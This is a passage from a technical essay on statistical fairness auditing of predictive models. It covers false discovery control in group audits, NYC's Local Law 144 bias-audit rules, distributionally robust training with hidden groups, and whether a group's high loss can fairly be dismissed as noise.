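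The guarantee is exact only in large samples. Cherian and Candès also tested a simpler version that issues yes-or-no certificates that a group's loss is acceptably low. They set the chance of issuing any false certificate at 10 per cent. In one simulation, the actual chance was 14.5 to 17 per cent with 100 to 400 records, and fell below 10 per cent only with 1,600. In another, the share of groups with acceptably low loss that received a certificate rose from 14.5 per cent with 100 records to 71 per cent with 1,600.

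To flag groups that may be badly served, they use a weaker standard, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were just within the tolerance. With 100 groups and a permitted rate of 10 per cent, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no more than its rank times 0.001. The auditor then flags the group with that p-value and all those before it. This method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, flags no groups in about nine audits out of ten when all 100 have the same error rate. It catches more badly served groups than Bonferroni's rule when there are many of them.

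Cherian and Candès applied it to the risk scores of 6,781 defendants in the COMPAS data, looking for combinations of race, sex and age with a false positive rate more than 5 points above average. The procedure flagged nearly every group under 25. Earlier research had reported a high false positive rate among black defendants, and the procedure traced this disparity to the younger ones. In a second audit, they looked for groups in which an unusually low share of people labelled high-risk went on to reoffend. This audit flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. Each of these groups contains the next, so the three flags may well reflect a single problem.

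### Which mistake is worse

Cherian and Candès apply the weaker standard to flags because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance that a group is well served. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) choose the standard according to the purpose of the audit. A false finding in a formal audit can harm an organisation, whereas in early screening it may be worse to miss a real problem. They therefore propose separate tests. The formal test declares a violation only if the lower confidence bound for the gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance. The screening tests allow more false alarms near the tolerance to miss fewer violations.

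Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, and the auditor looks at the group with an observed error rate of 34 per cent when the overall rate is 20. The usual normal approximation gives a lower bound of about 3 points for the group's gap, so the formal test correctly declares no violation. But the auditor would still conclude that the gap is at least 3 points, when it is actually zero. The bound is valid for a group chosen beforehand, but this one was chosen for its high error rate. For audits of several separate groups, Tang and colleagues combine their formal test with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

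Himmelreich and colleagues treat the choice as one about the burden of proof. Their optimist presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if some group's accuracy is clearly below a required standard. Their pessimist presumes that it is unfair and approves it only if every group's accuracy is clearly above the standard. The classifier in the example has a true accuracy of 80 per cent in all 100 groups, so it meets a standard of 70 per cent. With 50 records per group, the optimist approves it in about 97 audits out of 100, and the pessimist almost never does. The pessimist would need over 400 records per group to approve it reliably.

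The optimist's test has the opposite weakness. If a group has only ten records and the classifier gets five of them wrong, the upper end of the confidence interval for its accuracy is 76 per cent, so the optimist raises no objection.

### Overfitting to fairness

Sampling error does more damage when it affects training. If a bank used the 100 groups' records for worst-group training, it would concentrate on the group with the 34 per cent error rate and fit the model to chance variation in 50 people's records. Cousins, Kumar and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *To Pool or Not To Pool*, call this "overfitting to fairness". The model fits the training records of small or high-risk groups too closely, so those groups' training losses are lower than their expected losses.

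Their analysis covers a range of training goals between the average and the worst group:

(Σᵢ wᵢ · lossᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here wᵢ is the weight of group i. At p = 1 this is the weighted average loss, and as p grows it approaches the loss of the worst-off group.

Earlier bounds on how far a model could overfit a group depended only on that group's own number of records. Cousins and colleagues show that other groups' records also limit overfitting when all groups share one model. Training is unlikely to select a model that fits the noise in 50 people's records but does badly on thousands of others, so it effectively chooses from a smaller set of models. In simulations with linear and logistic regression, their bounds improved most for small groups. This protection is probably weakest when the goal is purely to improve the worst group's result, because only the worst group's loss then influences training.

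A bank that can collect more records also has to decide whom to collect them from. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, answer this for two groups that share a linear model. If the bank already knows how the features vary within each group, it should collect records from each group in proportion to that group's weight in the training goal multiplied by a measure of its variation. If the features vary equally in both groups, a bank that gives a 10 per cent minority the same weight as the majority should therefore take about half its records from the minority. If the bank also has to estimate the variation, and the groups follow very different patterns, a more even split is better even when the weights favour one group.

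### The smallest groups get the weakest protection

Weighting gaps by population share prevents false alarms but disadvantages small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues raised this objection to Kearns and colleagues' method, and it applies equally to Khani and colleagues' method, which uses the same weights at k = 1.

Himmelreich and colleagues point out that such weights can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is correct for 15 per cent of a small group and 85 per cent of people overall. If the group makes up 1 per cent of the records, its weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, which passes at a tolerance of 0.01. If the bank collects more records until the group makes up 20 per cent, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (misprinted as 0.014 in the paper), and the same model fails. A bank could therefore pass by keeping the group rare in its data.

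Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since an auditor can't tell from ten records whether a group is well served. But a group can be a small share of the population and still have many records. In a dataset of ten million people, a 1 per cent group has 100,000 records, enough to measure an error rate of 20 per cent to within about a quarter of a percentage point. Weighting by population share still divides that group's gap by 100. Margins like those of Cherian and Candès shrink as records accumulate, so a small group has a wide margin only while it has too few records for a precise estimate.

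### New York's 2 per cent rule

New York City's rules include a similar choice. Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a yearly bias audit. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each category of sex, race or ethnicity, and each combination of these, by dividing the share of its applicants who were selected by the share in the most selected category. *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, lets the auditor leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2 per cent of the data. It requires the published summary to justify the omission and still give the category's number of applicants and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio.

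The city added this exception after public comments, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the exception as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

An example in the rule, with 2,571 applicants, shows why an auditor might want the exception. Federal guidelines use an impact ratio of four fifths, or 0.8, as a rule of thumb for discrimination. The lowest ratio for any combination of sex and race is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90, the fourth highest of the 14 combinations. If the auditor leaves out this category and the two others below 2 per cent, the lowest ratio rises above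 the threshold to 0.806, for black men, based on 226 applicants.

But a percentage is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. The rule's other example has 168 applicants, four of them Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4 per cent of the data, so the auditor has to include them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate, with an impact ratio of 1.00. The auditor measures every other category against that rate. In an audit of a million applicants, the auditor could omit a category of 19,000 people, even though the standard error of its selection rate would be less than half a percentage point. A minimum number of records would separate reliable ratios from unreliable ones better than a minimum share.

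The law also does not require employers to take any specific action on the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025.

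## When is it a mistake to dismiss a group's high loss as noise?

With enough records, an auditor can measure a group's expected loss precisely, but this doesn't show why it is high. Part of the loss may be irreducible noise, which Chen and colleagues describe as the effect of unobserved variables.

### A hidden group in identical records

Suppose a hospital forecasts whether patients will recover on a standard drug. Among patients with identical records, 80 per cent belong to group A, where 90 per cent recover, and 20 per cent belong to group B, where 10 per cent recover. The difference is genetic, and the hospital has never tested for it. Overall, 74 per cent of these patients recover, so the best single forecast is 0.74. The table gives the expected log loss.

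| Method | Forecast | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training or marginal DRO | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| Joint DRO, α = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average-loss training with a genetic test | 0.90 for A, 0.10 for B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Marginal DRO changes nothing because all these patients have the same conditional risk of 0.57. The adversary in joint DRO can fill a fifth of the population with patients who did not recover, which lowers the forecast to 0.5. This cuts B's loss almost in half and raises A's. The hospital would choose this pessimistic model if it knew that both groups existed, could not tell who belonged to which, and wanted to minimise the higher of the two losses.

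But joint DRO did not detect the hidden group. If there were no hidden groups and every patient had a 74 per cent chance of recovery, the hospital would have the same records and joint DRO would again forecast 0.5. That forecast would raise every patient's expected loss from 0.57 to 0.69.

Pessimism can also harm a hidden minority. Suppose 20 per cent of the patients always recover and the other 80 per cent recover 67.5 per cent of the time. The records are still the same, but moving the forecast from 0.74 to 0.5 raises the loss for both groups, from 0.30 to 0.69 for the minority and from 0.64 to 0.69 for the majority. The change lowers a hidden group's loss only if fewer than about 63 per cent of its members recover.

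The genetic test helps both groups. It also shows that 0.25 of the original average loss of 0.57 counted as noise only because the hospital had not run the test.

### Setting a limit on hidden differences

Duchi and colleagues acknowledge that marginal DRO can be too optimistic when relevant features are missing. Their example is a model that predicts reoffending from the type of crime. Income, education and place of residence may also affect reoffending and vary with race, so two people convicted of the same crime can have different expected losses. Their extension asks the user to state how much the hidden features, C, could matter:

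|E[loss | X] − E[loss | X, C]| ≤ δ

At a forecast of 0.74, group B's expected loss is 0.67 above the average for patients with the same records, so δ must be at least 0.67. Adding δ to the marginal value gives an upper limit on the worst group's loss, here 1.24. But adding the same number to every model's value would not change which model has the lowest value.

Duchi and colleagues therefore give the adversary more freedom by splitting each case's weight into two parts. One part depends on recorded features and must change smoothly, as in marginal DRO. The other may depend on hidden features, but δ limits its size. In the version with p = 2, the weights of two patients with identical records can differ by up to 2δ, on the method's own scale.

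In the transport plan, this adds a fixed penalty to every transfer of loss, however similar the two cases are. At δ = 0, the method is marginal DRO. As δ grows, transfers stop being worthwhile and each loss stays with its own case, so the method becomes joint DRO.

A simplified version for the hospital shows the transition. The adversary chooses patient weights that average 1, and any two patients' weights may differ by at most the amount in the first column.

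| Largest difference in weight | Forecast | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 1.25 or more | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A first step to a forecast of 0.64 gives B about half the improvement that joint DRO would, and raises average loss by less than a fifth as much.

Duchi and colleagues tested the extension on a variant of their regression example, which has a predictable minority of 15 per cent and a noisy majority. In the variant, they replaced the majority's random noise with a hidden factor that takes a few values between −1 and 1. They trained models with α = 0.1 and measured the loss of the worst-off 5 per cent separately for each value of the hidden factor. As the hidden factor's influence grew, models trained with a larger δ tended to do better, which they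 call only "roughly" the result they expected. Joint DRO and average-loss training both did worse, so the unlimited caution of joint DRO was a mistake even though the hidden factor was real.

Choosing δ is difficult because the three hospital populations have identical records but need different values, so the hospital cannot determine δ from the records. Duchi and colleagues present the extension as a sensitivity analysis, in which one tries several values and sees how much the results change. The hospital would have to test some of its patients to do better.

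### Finding out what causes a gap

Chen and colleagues offer a way to investigate whether missing features are the problem. For squared loss, they split a group's expected loss into three parts:

group loss = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the part of a group's loss that no model can remove. Bias is the squared distance between the best possible forecast and the model's average forecast over many possible training sets. Variance measures how much the model's forecasts change from one training set to another. The gap in loss between two groups is the sum of their gaps in noise, bias and variance, and each of these calls for a different response.

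| Source of the gap | Typical cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has too few records | Collect more records |
| Noise | The features predict one group's outcomes less well | Measure new features |

Variance is the easiest to check, because a developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and see whether the gap shrinks. Bias is harder to measure on its own, but if two models make forecasts for the same people, the noise is identical and cancels when the developer compares the models' losses.

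Chen and colleagues found that a model predicted book review ratings less accurately when the book's author was a woman, with a squared error of 0.358 against 0.224 for men. Their estimates suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender could remove the gap entirely, so it might have been a mistake to conclude that reviews of women's books were harder to predict.

In their test on census data, a model predicted whether people earned over $50,000 and made more errors for men than for women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the difference in false negative rates between the sexes by 40 per cent. But they estimated that even with unlimited records, differences of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates would remain.

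Noise may account for much of what remains, but it is hard to measure. One method, which compares similar people, estimated the lowest achievable error rate at 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women. Another estimated it at no more than 4 per cent for men, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong. Chen and colleagues note that no estimate of noise is guaranteed to converge on the true value without further assumptions about the data.

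To decide what to measure next, the researchers look for clusters of people in which the gap in error rates between groups is unusually large. In executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women but only 16 per cent of the high-earning men. In other occupations it missed 54 per cent of the women and 46 per cent of the men. The researchers suggest that the recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men, so finer job categories could help. In a test on intensive-care records, error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12 to 30 per cent across ethnic groups, so it would be sensible to look for missing information about these patients.

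New features can also make forecasts less certain. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, give the example of a model that compares each patient with similar past patients. If a hospital adds every patient's height and weight for each year of life, the extra detail reduces noise but increases variance, because few past patients will still count as similar.

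Wang, Gao and He (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, distinguish more broadly between discrimination inherent in the data distribution and discrimination caused by developers' choices. They find that existing fairness methods remove the second kind well on standard datasets, but have much room for improvement in handling the first kind when data has missing values. A gap can thus be inherent in the data even if nothing inherent in the people causes it, since someone could often have recorded the missing values. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators describe uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, so that decision makers can see whether more information would reduce it.

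### Equal noise, unequal losses

A group can have a higher loss even when its features are no noisier than anyone else's. In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) assume that true features determine outcomes exactly, by the same rule for everyone. The model receives only features distorted by random errors, which have the same average size for every group, yet its losses still differ between groups.

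In an example adapted from theirs, a model estimates students' knowledge from their exam scores. Two thirds of the students attend a school where knowledge averages 1, with a variance of 0.5. The rest attend a school where it averages 4, with a variance of 1. Exam scores equal knowledge plus random error with a variance of 1 at both schools. The best linear prediction of knowledge is 0.55 + 0.73 × score.

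Because part of each score is error, the model pulls its predictions towards the overall average of 2. The smaller school is further from that average, so on average the model underestimates its students by 0.55 but overestimates the others by only 0.27.

| Information available to the model | Squared loss, larger school | Squared loss, smaller school |
|---|---|---|
| One exam | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| One exam and the student's school | 0.34 | 0.52 |
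| Average of four exams | 0.22 | 0.25 |

These figures assume unlimited data, so more students would not close the gap. Telling the model which school a student attends removes the average underestimate and lowers both losses. But two students with the same exam score from different schools would then get predictions 1.8 points apart. Fitting a separate model for each school would also leave a gap, with losses of 0.33 and 0.50. Khani and Liang suggest measuring features repeatedly to estimate and correct the error. In this example, averaging four exams nearly eliminates the gap.

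Missing features are an extreme case of the same problem, since a feature with unlimited error carries no information. Khani and Liang tested both kinds of noise on real data by adding random errors to features or removing them. As noise increased, the gap in squared error between racial groups grew in data on crime in American communities. It also grew in data on law students, 86 per cent of whom were white, when the model could not use race. The gap between male and female law students did not grow, which is what the theory predicts for groups with similar averages and variances.

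### Is a group wronged if its outcomes are harder to predict?

Features often carry more information about one group than another. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measured how much a single feature could improve income predictions for two groups of full-time workers in each American state. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as predictive for non-white workers as for white workers. In 86 per cent of states, the predictive value of being a householder differed extremely between the two racial groups.

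If a difference in losses is due to luck, arguably nobody has been wronged. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) argues that people's risk of causing an accident can justify treating them unequally but actual accidents cannot, because differences in outcome among equally risky people are mainly brute luck. By the same reasoning, the twenty defaulters among a hundred equally risky borrowers have no complaint about an accurate forecast of 20 per cent. But this reasoning does not apply to the patients in group B, who are less likely to recover than those in group A even though their records are identical.

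In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is just only if it could not perform better for systematically disadvantaged groups without performing disproportionately worse for advantaged ones. They consider a performance gap less unjust if it is an "innocent statistical artefact" and more unjust if it stems from past injustice. They also hold that predictions themselves can be unjust, apart from any decisions based on them.

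High loss caused by thin credit files is hard to dismiss as innocent noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as high for minority mortgage applicants as for others. They point out that unequal access to credit leaves unequal credit histories, which then affect later access. They also estimate that equally precise scores would get more minority applicants approved, and that nearly half of these extra approvals would correct inefficient rejections, in which the lender turned down a loan that made economic sense at the time. The noise therefore harms people who could have repaid, and lenders could reduce it by obtaining better information.

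It is less clear how a model should treat a group while the noise remains. *Maximin Relative Improvement* compares groups by the share of their possible improvement that a model achieves. This criterion doesn't require equal losses, and it avoids a problem with minimax regret, which in one of the paper's comparisons left white workers worse off than the baseline model did. But like regret, it takes the recorded features as given. If the hospital has no genetic test, no model can improve forecasts for group B separately, and the criterion gives the hospital no reason to get the test.

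*Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) treats irreducible noise as a disadvantage that can justify extra weight. When institutions train a shared model without pooling their data, one option it offers is to give more weight to those with the least predictable outcomes. The extra weight cannot reduce the noise, but it may make the model fit those institutions better at the expense of others. The method also estimates noise from the model's output probabilities, which would be 0.74 for both A and B.

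### Who should pay for precaution?

In the hospital, moving the forecast from 0.74 to 0.5 lowers the loss by an average of 0.55 for each patient in B and raises it by 0.29 for each patient in A. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could accept this change. But A has four times as many members, so the total loss rises. Applying Lazar and Stone's principle would require judging whether A's loss is disproportionate and whether B, a group defined by an unknown gene, is systematically disadvantaged at all.

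Cen and Raghavan make the strongest case for precaution, arguing that people have a right to be an exception to a data-driven rule. Nobody can identify all the exceptions in advance, so a decision maker should not presume that an accurate rule suits the person in question. The more harm a decision could do, the more certain the decision maker should be before making it. Their extreme example is a newborn whom a model predicts will commit murder. Even if the model used everything anyone could know at birth, too much would remain uncertain to justify locking the child up for life. The argument applies whether the uncertainty comes from missing features or pure chance, so nobody has to tell them apart.

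But this argument supports caution in decisions, and a pessimistic forecast can have the opposite effect. For example, it can make a bank with a strict threshold reject applicants who nearly always repay. Joint DRO shifts forecasts towards outcomes the model predicted badly, even when acting on the new forecast does more harm.

A fairness method may also harm the group it is meant to help. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) warns that when a model cannot reliably infer group membership, the method may reduce inequality by making performance worse for every group. The paper describes this as more troubling than ordinary levelling down, where at least one disadvantaged group is better off. In the hospital population where a fifth of patients always recover, for example, joint DRO equalises the two groups' losses by raising both.

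*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to prefer better information. It counts two kinds of unfairness: forecasts that are too high or low for a group, and different average forecasts for members of different groups who had the same outcome. If a model's forecasts are calibrated overall, the total is

total unfairness = mean squared error × difference in group make-up between the two outcomes

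In the hospital, group B makes up 69 per cent of patients who do not recover and 3 per cent of those who do. A genetic test would lower the mean squared error from 0.19 to 0.09 and so cut total unfairness by more than half, while adjustments that reduce accuracy would increase it. The identity does not settle the case against joint DRO, because it requires calibrated forecasts and joint DRO forecasts 0.5 for patients who recover 74 per cent of the time.

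Until it has a test, the hospital can keep the accurate forecast and use it cautiously. For example, it could examine every patient after two weeks and change the drug for those who are not improving. Patients in group A would have to attend an extra appointment, but the hospital would not have to tell them that their chance of recovery was only 50 per cent.
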